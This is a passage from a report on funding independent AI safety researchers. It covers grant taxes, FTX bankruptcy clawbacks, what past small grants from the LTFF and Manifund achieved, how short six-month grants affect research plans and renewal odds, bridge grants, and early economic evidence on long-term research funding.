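Income tax applies to the roughly $22,120 left after subtracting half of that tax, the insurance and a standard deduction of $16,100. The rate is 10% on the first $12,400 and 12% on the rest, so the income tax is about $2,410. This estimate leaves out smaller deductions and credits, and assumes that the grant counts as self-employment income, which can depend on its terms.

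The grant's headline rate is $100,000 a year, but the programmer's monthly take-home pay is only a little above the $5,000 in living costs assumed earlier, with no paid leave or employer's pension. If the programmer earned another $45,000 from a job in the other half of the year, some of the income would fall into the 22% tax bracket, and the grant would be worth only about $4,800 a month after tax.

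The sponsor's $5,000 fee comes out before tax, so it reduces take-home pay by only about $3,300. In return, the sponsor runs the payroll. With a direct grant, the programmer has to set aside nearly $8,800 of the $50,000 for taxes.

### When the funder goes bankrupt

A recipient may have to repay a grant even after spending it. After FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, some researchers tried to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's 2023 summary of a Reuters report.

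Within days of FTX's collapse, Molly (2022), then Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* how a bankrupt company can reclaim past payments for its creditors. A *preference claim* covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, in this case since about August 11. A *fraudulent conveyance claim* can cover payments from the previous two years that allegedly moved money out of creditors' reach. It can succeed even against a grantee who did nothing wrong and knew nothing about the fraud. Researchers still waiting for promised money might have a claim if they had a binding agreement, but Molly could not say whether any money would be left to pay them.

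Early on, *Clawbacks* (2022) advised against spending FTX money for the time being, but this was little help to people who had already spent it on rent. In December, FTX announced a way to return money voluntarily. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* (Molly, 2022) strongly recommended seeing a bankruptcy lawyer first and getting a written release from further claims, since a grantee without one might have to pay twice. A commenter added that someone who received a grant in 2022 and repaid it in a later year might still owe self-employment tax for 2022. For the grant in the budget above, that tax would be more than $6,000.

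Organizations that still had the money could return it fairly easily. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had spent little of its $1.25 million FTX grant and set the full amount aside (ARC, *Funding from FTX*, 2022). It returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. BERI, a charity that supports university researchers, returned all its FTX funds.

GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary charity and had already directed it to the charities it recommends. The FTX bankruptcy estate asked GiveWell and the intermediary to each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds in May 2024, so the charities it had funded did not have to repay the money.

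Lightcone's case was the most difficult. Habryka says it had received about $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. FTX's estate rejected a settlement offer and sued, adding to its claim a $1 million deposit that Habryka says Lightcone never owned. Every lawyer he interviewed had told him not to answer the estate's early messages, advice he later thought was a mistake. Lightcone returned about half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp provided $1.7 million toward the settlement, partly as an advance. Tallinn will withhold half the money from grants later recommended for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million.

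These claims also showed the risk of sharing a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Habryka says the estate sent its messages to the Center without distinguishing between the Center's projects. Effective Ventures, which sponsored CEA and the career advice group 80,000 Hours, repaid $26,786,503, all the FTX money it had received in 2022. *EV updates*, the post that reported the repayment, also announced that Effective Ventures' projects would become separate legal entities, partly because the crisis had made the downsides of centralization clearer.

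The FTX estate had less to gain from pursuing individuals. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner who found that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, or roughly $1.4 million each. FTX had made more than 1,200 donations, and the estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing. But Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment. Such a letter can frighten someone into hiring a lawyer even if the estate would never have sued.

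The FTX estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, anyone who had not been sued, and had not signed an agreement extending the deadline, should now be safe under American law. A demand letter did not extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand said the limit there is six years, so he was not yet completely certain he was safe. But he doubted the estate would hire lawyers there to recover one person's salary.

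## What small early grants have produced

Funders have written at length about how they choose grants to independent researchers, but much less about what those grants produced. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants in nine years, and the only systematic check on its recipients seems to be a review of 23 early ones. Most other evidence consists of successes that a funder picked out afterwards.

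### Twenty-three grants, two years later

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the November 2018 and April 2019 grant rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. The April round was much larger and paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). Sempere excluded five grants totaling $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. He briefly searched Google and two internet forums for each remaining grant, then judged whether it had achieved its purpose or something equally valuable.

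| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%. The true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 74%, depending on how the six grants he couldn't judge turned out. Those six averaged $48,000, compared with $30,300 for the rest. He first took a lack of information as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some grants, he learned that the recipients had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

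Sempere published only two of his assessments. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund had paid him $39,000 in each of those years, a view would have cost about 8 cents (Sempere's figure is 7). Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, although he couldn't tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors. The other assessment was of a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organizer told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere found this hard to check from outside Russia, and judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

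He kept the other assessments private because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he might be wrong. Some of the fund's managers saw them and found them at least somewhat useful, but nobody else can check what he counted as a failure.

Recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than the others. Sempere thought this fitted a pattern in which people work for free, show they can do the work and get paid later. The finding supports the LTFF managers' habit of relying on an applicant's track record, but people who can't afford to work for free may never build one.

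Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A success rate can't really show whether it was. Suppose two funds each make 20 grants of $30,000. In the first, 15 grants each do $50,000 worth of good, and in the second, one grant does $3 million worth and the rest achieve nothing. The first fund has a 75% success rate and produces $750,000 of value, while the second has a 5% success rate and produces four times as much. Sempere's categories don't distinguish a workshop that went a little better than planned from a grant that changed the field.

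The same problem arises when critics examine a single grant. *Review of past grants* questions $100,000 for a video game and argues that donors expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. In one reply, someone who had worked at Lightcone Infrastructure pointed out that most software start-ups don't produce anything either, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of engineering at market salaries. The writer also warned donors not to expect such analysis from anyone funding work on the long-term future, because it doesn't exist. This is a fair defense of any one failed grant, but defending a whole fund this way also requires counting its successes.

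### A recommendation based on process

Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF itself. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) found that the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money, but that its managers needed to record their reasons better and answer applicants faster. Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF and split the budget of its own catastrophic risks fund equally between the LTFF and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy.

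Each evaluation took about ten days of researchers' time, including planning and correspondence. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, described other obstacles to evaluation that would also apply to the LTFF. Experts often disagree about whether a grant was good, there are few direct ways to see what a project changed, and there are no agreed measures. Townsend also noted that his team lacked deep expertise in the subject, and found no clear reason to prefer either fund to the other. The recommendation therefore meant that the LTFF looked like a sensible choice among the few funds available, and was not based on a measurement of what its grants had achieved.

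The evaluation is also out of date. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed another look at the LTFF among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but the fund closed first. Giving What We Can doesn't apply its 2023 verdict to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because that fund has new full-time managers and a narrower purpose. This is consistent with the original evaluation, because if the main evidence for a fund is how its managers make decisions, new managers need a new evaluation. Giving What We Can does consider it a good sign that the old managers gave the new fund about $1 million that they could have distributed as grants themselves.

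An evaluation of the new fund will probably come in early 2027. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight candidates for evaluation in 2026, but only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready. Giving What We Can will hold at least part of the donations made from October onward until the 2027 results are in, and it accepts that the candidates might all fail.

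### The successes Manifund cites

In its appeal for 2026, Manifund cited the regrants it considers its best and argued that a few large successes can prove the value of a program in which many grants fail.

| Project | Regrants | Other money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200, August 2023 | $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later in 2023; $3.5M from Coefficient Giving in 2025 | Numerous papers; merged into Resolution in 2026 |
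| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | Later grants from the LTFF, SFF and others | Open-source tools used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | Not published | A widely used software library; a senior post at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Over $2M for the organization he later founded | Tests of Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare |
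| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | Not published | A standard test in its subfield |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, 2023–24 | Later grants from Coefficient Giving and others | Growth from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | About $2M beforehand from Open Philanthropy and SFF | Growth from eight people to about forty; early tests for scheming by AI systems |

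The link between funding and results is clearest for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of test questions on biological, chemical and other dangerous knowledge. A doctoral student and an undergraduate used $190,000 in grant money to pay consultants for about 3,600 questions, or roughly $53 each. Researchers who try to remove such knowledge from AI models now use the questions to check whether it is gone.

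Bloom had already worked independently for six months when a $25,000 grant paid for six more. In that time he released SAE Lens, a library for splitting a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Neuronpedia, which he later worked with, started as a game and succeeded only after changing its plan. Its first funding was a $2,500 grant, which may have mattered a great deal, but the grantmaker was backing a person more than the product that eventually worked.

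The effect of Long's five weeks of paid research is harder to assess. He described the grant as "absolutely clutch", but he did not found Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, until a year later. Other funders then gave Eleos nearly 300 times what Joel Becker had given Long. Without the grant, Long would quite possibly have reached the same point a little later.

The regrants to Apollo made up only about a seventh of its early funding, and Manifund finds them less exciting because larger funders had already funded Apollo. Manifund still estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo's company raised about $20 million from investors in 2026.

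Manifund chose these examples after asking an AI model to rank its past regrants in hindsight. They total about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million it had regranted. The rest went to nearly 200 other projects, and the appeal includes almost nothing about how those turned out.

Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) describes a more ordinary result. Gavin Leech received $9,000 from two regrantors to update his overview of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy heard about the project through Manifund and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The overview came out in December 2024 but got about half as many upvotes as the previous one, and Leech never produced the planned version for policymakers. Richardson, who works for Manifund, would still have made the grant, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less enthusiastic.

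### Three grants that fitted badly

Richardson also names three regrants that he thinks suited the program poorly. In one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark. Epoch already had money from large funders, and other donors couldn't learn much from a secret proposal. Richardson also worried that AI companies might train on the benchmark and make their systems more capable.

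Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication of the Center for AI Safety. He runs the center and became the publication's editor-in-chief. Richardson thought a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own projects could give to the center directly.

Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a European group working on risk management. Richardson feared that the group was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave defended the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups making progress in the EU and that it couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy.

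None of these is a documented failure. Austin Chen of Manifund added that some of the recipients deserved much more money, but that regranting was the wrong way to provide it. He used the three cases to give a general warning about large grants from one very busy person to organizations that already have plenty of money. Two of Manifund's celebrated grants partly fit that description. Hendrycks was the only regrantor behind WMDP, and Apollo had $2 million before Manifund's regrantors got involved. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was similar to WMDP but was two weeks old and had had less time to show results. His objection suggests that a grant can be good even if it is a poor fit for regranting.

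### Did Timaeus return 53 times the money?

Manifund makes its boldest claim about Timaeus, which began as a six-month project to study how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Evan Hubinger, its main early funder, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland. The first goal was to learn whether the approach was worth pursuing, and Richardson thinks it was.

Manifund (2026) calculates what the grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Three years later it merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of this:

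0.20 × $160,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53.

The regrantors' $143,200 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million regranted in all, so Manifund argues that one grant has more than repaid the program. If the regrantors had held impact certificates, they could have sold them at the merger and spent the money on new projects.

The result depends directly on the 20%. If *c* is the share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus, the regrantors' stake is worth

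*c* × $160,000,000 × $143,200 / $599,700 ≈ *c* × $38.2 million.

For the stake to reach $5.2 million, *c* has to be at least 5.2 / 38.2, or about 13.6%. The size of the grant also matters. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

| Credit to Timaeus | Stake, counting $160M | Stake, counting $108M |
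|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8M | $2.6M |
| 13.6% | $5.2M | $3.5M |
| 20% | $7.6M | $5.16M |
| 50% | $19.1M | $12.9M |

With Manifund's own 20%, the base grant alone leaves the stake just short of repaying the program.

A 20% share looks low by headcount, since Resolution lists seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund reduced the share because Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, may deserve much of the credit, and Resolution's research directors will report to him. But counting founders doesn't show how much difference Timaeus made. If Coefficient would have given Irving $130 million without Timaeus, then Timaeus brought in the other $30 million, or 19% of the $160 million total. If Coefficient would have given him $150 million, the figure is 6%. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which is closer.

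The start-up comparison also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, the early investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that each year's donors buy the same fraction of the project's impact, and it counts each year's donations as one round. Under those assumptions, the price of a stake rises 53-fold, but the early donors' stake shrinks in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If donors buy 20% in each round, the early donors keep 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original stake. Their return falls to 27 times their money, and the $7.6 million becomes $3.9 million. The claim to have repaid the program holds only if donors buy less than about 12% in each round.

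An even bigger problem is that the calculation measures impact by the size of a later grant. Resolution will spend the $160 million, but its research could be worth far more or far less than that, and the 53-fold figure would be the same even if it discovered nothing. Part of the increase also has little to do with Timaeus, because grants have grown across the field. Coefficient's annual commitments to AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Dividing by six, as a rough adjustment, would reduce the return from 53 to about 9.

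Richardson wrote in 2025 that Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, although this wasn't guaranteed. Hoogland believes that the public support from Manifund helped him win later grants, and says that it let the team start months earlier. If the grant's only effect was to start three years of work three months sooner, and we value that head start at a twelfth of the $7.6 million, it would be worth about $640,000. That would still be an excellent result, at more than four times the grant, but only an eighth of what the program had given away.

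Finally, Manifund picked its best case after seeing the results. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", so the comparison uses the most favorable outcome available in the field. Suppose one small project in 200 eventually becomes part of something this large, whoever funds it. A funder who chose 201 projects with no special skill would have a

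1 − (199/200)²⁰¹ ≈ 63%

chance of backing at least one. The real rate is unknown, and Hubinger had good reasons to choose Timaeus. But a single spectacular result can't show that regrantors choose better than other funders do.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would follow up on every grant, including those whose recipients have lost touch with the funder. One LTFF manager expected to check past grants mainly when recipients reapplied, but someone whose project failed may never apply again. Researchers would need to choose their measures before looking at the results. These could include whether recipients finished the work, whether anyone used it, whether recipients stayed in the field and what other funding they received.

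They would also need to compare recipients with similar applicants who were rejected, ideally people just above the funding bar with people just below it. Comparing all the LTFF's recipients with everyone it turned down would overstate the fund's effect, because its managers tried to choose the strongest applicants. The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022, so a researcher could compare the recipients of the 28% of earlier grants that fell below the new bar with applicants who had similar ratings but were turned down in 2023, while allowing for changes in the job market after FTX collapsed.

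That might give about 70 people in each group, enough to detect only large effects. For example, if 35% of the rejected applicants were still working on AI safety three years later, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if at least about 58% of recipients were too. Detecting a gap of 15 percentage points with the same reliability would require about 170 people in each group. Another study could compare the 33 projects funded in the grantmaking.ai round with the 58 that reviewers endorsed but couldn't afford to fund. In a future round, the organizers could choose among the borderline projects by lottery, so that the funded and unfunded groups differed only by chance.

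Even a good study of this kind would miss much of the value funders hope for. If most of the value comes from one project in 200, two groups of 70 may contain no such project. The study could show whether grants keep people in research and help them finish their work, but funders would still have to investigate their rare successes one by one.

Privacy is a smaller obstacle, because researchers could publish totals without naming anyone, much as EA Funds plans to include its private grants in the Transformative AI Fund's overall figures. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Two hours of checking for each of 140 people, at $100 an hour, would cost $28,000, less than the LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023.

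## What a six-month grant does to a research plan

Whether a grant keeps someone in research depends partly on how long the money lasts. At $5,000 a month, a $30,000 grant gives our programmer six months to produce something and find the next grant. Grants typically last six months or less.

### How long the grants are

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published a one-line description of most of its grants, and many of these include the grant's length. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list the grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list those from the following twelve months. The table counts every grant with a stated length in months or years.

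| Length | Jan 2022 to Apr 2023 | May 2023 to Apr 2024 | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under six months | 36 | 36 | 72 | 39% |
| Six months | 29 | 30 | 59 | 32% |
| Seven to nine months | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4% |
| One year | 25 | 14 | 39 | 21% |
| Longer than a year | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3% |

Of these 183 grants, 72% lasted six months or less. The share lasting at least a year fell from 30% in the first period to 17% in the second, perhaps because the fund was short of money for part of 2023. Of the six grants longer than a year, one paid for a PhD and another for a dissertation.

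The count is incomplete, since about a third of the grants in the second list have no stated length, and the count includes a few grants for biosecurity and other subjects. Some of the work was also naturally short. One person needed a month for a literature review, and several wanted about four months to finish projects they had begun in the MATS training program. But the fund also gave six-month grants to people doing open-ended research on how neural networks work.

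Manifund doesn't list the lengths of its grants. Only two of the 88 projects in its latest regranting cycle have a length in their titles, and both lasted three months. Another proposal on the site was for one month of research before MATS.

Short grants can add up to a longer period of work. The LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, according to Zhang and colleagues. The fund's lists show him working on language-model tools for researchers in January 2022, on how AI systems acquire values in September 2022, and on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable patterns inside a neural network, in October 2023. His best-known results came from the work on sparse autoencoders. He may have benefited from the freedom to change direction, though a two-year grant could have allowed that too.

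### Applying again at week 16

Suppose a fund takes eight weeks to decide and two more to pay. Our programmer has a 26-week grant and wants no gap before the next one, so the new application has to go in by the end of week 16. If setup takes the first four weeks, the programmer will have about twelve weeks of results to include. On a 52-week grant, the programmer can wait until week 42 to apply and has more than three times as long to get results.

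Applying in week 16 also leaves little time to recover from a rejection, because the answer arrives in week 24, two weeks before the money runs out. A programmer who wants eight weeks to look for a job after a rejection has to apply by week 10.

| Time to decide | Apply by, on a 26-week grant | Apply by, on a 52-week grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Week 22 | Week 48 |
| 8 weeks | Week 16 | Week 42 |
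| 16 weeks | Week 8 | Week 34 |

The first row is close to BlueDot's average for career grants, and the second uses the upper end of the Transformative AI Fund's stated range. The third roughly matches the wait of the LTFF applicant who heard nothing for four months in 2023. With a wait that long, someone on a six-month grant has to ask for more money before most research projects have any results.

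Funding rounds make planning harder still. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says Lightcone Commons will hold rounds about every three months. Its first round was due to take two months to reach recommendations, and funders then had up to two months to pay. At that pace, a researcher on a 26-week grant has to apply by about week 9 to avoid a gap in funding. If no deadline falls in those weeks, the researcher has to apply before the current grant starts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round takes longer, though both programs can make faster grants to some applicants.

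The LTFF's grant lists suggest that renewals often didn't line up with the end of a grant. Samuel Brown received a six-month stipend in July 2022 and his next grant ten months later. Sviatoslav Chalnev received two six-month stipends nine months apart. But Max Kaufmann received a four-month stipend and a second grant four months later. These gaps are between award dates, so they don't show when each stipend began or whether someone else paid in between.

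### The odds of reaching a third year

A three-year project needs five renewals if each grant lasts six months, and two if each lasts a year. If every renewal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *n* grants after winning the first is

*p*ⁿ⁻¹.

If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, a researcher on six-month grants has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing three years, compared with 64% (0.8²) for a researcher on one-year grants. The researcher on six-month grants would need a 91% chance of success at each renewal to match that.

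The 80% is an assumption, because funders don't seem to publish renewal rates. The Long-Term Future Fund's overall acceptance rate, including desk rejections, fell from 37% in the first period to 19% in the second. People with a previous grant presumably did better, but renewal was not automatic. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund's list of fictionalized cases that it narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent research.

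Renewals aren't independent either, because someone who has won three is probably better than average and likely to win a fourth. Suppose half of researchers have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half have 65%. The average is still 80% at the first renewal, but now 44% complete three years on six-month grants and 66% on one-year grants. The gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 22.

A researcher can also lose funding without doing anything wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the LTFF kept raising its funding bar as its money ran low in 2023, until around September, and later lowered it to roughly its early-2023 level. One commenter on *Uncommon career advice* won money in one Survival and Flourishing Fund round but not in a later one, and reasoned that better projects had come along. Six-month grants expose a researcher to these changes more than twice as often as one-year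 grants do.

The original funder may also have closed by the time a researcher needs a renewal. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* warned that other small-grant programs were often short-lived or had high minimum grants. It argued for the LTFF, which has since closed as well.

### Working without an employer

Researchers disagree about how much time fundraising takes. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an older account, estimates that each application takes about a day and gets a reply in around a month. At that rate, applying to four funders every six months takes about 3% of a person's working days. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, from 2024, describes a harder year after a researcher left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit. Leaving, applying for grants and looking for a job took up much of the researcher's research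 time in the first half of the year. The researcher still had no grant and hoped to live partly on small monthly donations instead of regularly justifying the work to funders.

Isolation can waste more time than filling in forms. *Retrospective* (2025), by someone else who had left MIRI, describes dreading each day at the desk and being unable to decide which skills to learn. The writer eventually applied for anything that taught experimental work, because most of the mentors seemed to be there. In 2026 a commenter on *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* described preparing an independent project, then dropping it because another paper had done much the same work. Without a mentor or regular feedback, the commenter found it hard to tell whether a question was worth asking. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a milder problem, a linear algebra course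 that turned out to be much more rigorous than the work required.

The LTFF's managers recognized this problem. When they paid for nine months of Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, they thought the degree would be easier on him than independent research, partly because universities offer more social support and mental health safeguards. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, recommended $50,000 for six months of Joseph Bloom's independent research but also encouraged him to apply for jobs. Larsen thought people generally get more done in an organization, though he doubted that Bloom would get one of the few places.

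Short grants may also lead researchers to choose easier questions. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun wishes the typical AI safety researcher would take on more ambitious problems and says jobs and funding both discourage this. He still considers narrow research valuable, especially for beginners. This is one researcher's impression, but the schedule of a six-month grant makes it plausible. A researcher who has to show results by week 16 has good reason to prefer an experiment that will certainly produce a chart to a theory that may take two years.

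A grant can also free someone from pressure to publish. The LTFF gave an anonymous biosecurity researcher $17,000 to look for weaknesses that new technology might create. The fund manager valued the researcher's ability to work discreetly, which is difficult in universities because careers there depend on publications.

There is less evidence about housing and visas, but a person whose income ends in six months may struggle to sign a year's lease or satisfy immigration officials. Zhang and colleagues list a grant that gave Sienka Dounia $8,500 for three months, including the move from Chad to London. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page lists a cheaper option, an office in Serbia for "frugal" AI safety researchers. Its organizer advertises convenient time zones and favorable visa rules, especially for Chinese and Russian citizens.

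The LTFF's managers estimated that some of their grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. Grants also came without health insurance, an office or job security. Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund, believes Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. He counted their LTFF-funded work among the most meaningful advances of 2023, though a senior researcher told him that Anthropic's own version was much more valuable. The researchers who moved continued their work with better support, but the field loses more when someone gives up altogether. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, another older account, describes nine months of funding, followed by rejections from two funds and a decision to leave.

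Independence suits some people very well. In 2025 the *Understanding Trust* researcher obtained funding for 2025 and 2026, published a second conference paper and wrote a post every day in November. By the time of the update, the researcher was raising money for 2027. The researcher also had more runway than the grants provided, so a slow reply from one funder mattered less. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes earning about $90,000 a year while choosing every research question. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends having at least three years of runway before quitting a job, including a year to work out how to earn more. At our programmer's $5,000 a month, three years would require $180,000 in savings.

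### Why funders keep grants short

Funders mostly use short grants to find out whether an unproven person can do research. One of the LTFF's guest managers described its approach as paying people for about six months to try alignment research, then continuing to support them if they did well. In their report for December 2021, Bergal and colleagues describe an applicant who wanted $14,125 for three months to build a tool showing what the parts of a neural network do. The manager considered the idea speculative but worth trying, and the grant worth renewing if the results looked promising.

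The fund took a similar chance on a team of four that asked for $167,480 to spend six months continuing a MATS project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. None of the four had an established research record, and Larsen found their ideas reasonable but not amazing, but he wanted to see how they did. Few funders would have given the team $1 million for three years on that evidence.

Short grants also let a fund change its priorities as AI develops. In 2024 the LTFF raised its bar for research on the inner workings of neural networks because other funders and employers had become more interested in the subject. If it had given three-year grants to everyone it funded in that area in 2022, it would have been paying many of them until 2025. The case for short grants has become stronger since 2024, because AI systems have improved so quickly that a three-year research plan may be obsolete before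 it is half finished.

Funders also worry about researchers who depend on a single donor. When Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, decided to leave a few smaller causes, Open Philanthropy apologized to grantees for the unpleasant surprise. Those causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, but a group that relied on their funding could still lose most of its budget. A researcher who applies to several funders every year is less exposed if one foundation changes its mind.

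A researcher on short grants may still have only one funder. Logan Smith received $40,000 from the LTFF each time. Vanessa Kosoy had two funders for a two-year stipend, and the LTFF and MIRI each paid half.

### The saving, and what it leaves out

The financial case for short grants is easy to see. Suppose a fund gives ten people $40,000 each for six months, then supports the three most promising for the rest of a three-year period. The total is

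10 × $40,000 + 3 × 5 × $40,000 = $1.0 million.

Ten three-year grants cost

10 × 6 × $40,000 = $2.4 million.

With the whole $2.4 million, the fund could try out 24 people and keep about seven of them for three years. The short grants require 22 more evaluations than the long ones. At five hours each and $100 an hour, these cost $11,000, less than 1% of the saving.

The calculation assumes that the fund can identify the right three people from an application sent in week 16, and that it never loses one of them afterwards. Suppose instead that three in ten applicants would do valuable long-term work, the fund renews only their grants, and each renewal succeeds at the rate in the first column below. The middle column shows how many of these researchers $2.4 million would support for the full three years. The last column shows the same number if short grants deter some good researchers, so that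 only two in ten applicants would do valuable long-term work.

| Success rate at each renewal | Three in ten applicants are good | Two in ten applicants are good |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Ten three-year grants would support three good researchers. At an 80% renewal rate, the six-month grants support only slightly more, and they support fewer if good people stay away. The table favors long grants in two ways. It gives no credit for someone who does two good years and then leaves, and it doesn't account for people with three-year grants who may quit too. Even so, a fund that wants the benefits of short grants has to renew its best people very reliably.

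The effect on people who never apply is the hardest to measure, because they don't appear in any fund's records. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. Others probably make that choice before applying, especially if they have children or would have to leave a good job. A fund that looks only at its applicants may conclude that six months is enough, because people who need longer went elsewhere.

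### Bridge grants

When one grant ends before the next begins, a researcher may need a bridge grant to cover the gap. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues list $12,000 for someone's living expenses while they waited two months to start at an American think tank, and $11,560 to help another person finish a report on AI governance. Even these small grants each required another application and another decision by grantmakers who were already behind with their work.

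Small organizations face the same gap with more salaries to pay. In March 2024 the LTFF granted $272,800 to Apart Research for its short research events and fellowships. Fifteen months later Apart was appealing for urgent support on Manifund because its funding would end in June 2025. It raised about $135,000, less than half of the earlier grant. Regrantors gave $115,000 of this, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. Apart said that an LTFF manager had rated its latest application very highly but that the fund could not afford it.

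A founder of another small group was surprised by how quickly $125,000 went. More than half paid for computing and contractors, and the rest could cover two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. The founder was also spending $5,000 a month of personal savings and heard nothing from the funder during each six-month cycle. The founder suggested that a grant too small for the work might be worse than none, because it keeps a project barely running.

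In July and August 2025, three regrantors gave about $18,000 in bridge funding to TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inside of language models, including $13,000 from Neel Nanda. A small, well-timed grant to free software that other researchers use can prevent disruption to many projects.

Lyptus Research received a much larger grant in April 2026, $150,000 in bridge funding. Together, the grants to Apart, TransformerLens and Lyptus came to about $283,000, or 14% of what Manifund's regrantors gave that cycle. Lyptus got its money from Joel Becker, who already thought highly of its leader. A new group in Sydney with the same cash problem but no such supporter would have had to start again with an application form.

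## Evidence on longer funding and ways to provide it

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI safety researchers do better work on longer grants. The closest evidence comes from economists' studies of how the length and terms of a grant affect university research.

### What long support did for biologists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding medical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, appointed scientists for five years and let them choose and change their questions. The first review was lenient, and a scientist who failed a review still got two more years of declining support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, typically paid for a defined project for three to five years and stopped paying if it didn't renew the grant.

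The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH grants. HHMI picks people it expects to do well, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefit of its funding. The economists therefore used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI's appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed over time.

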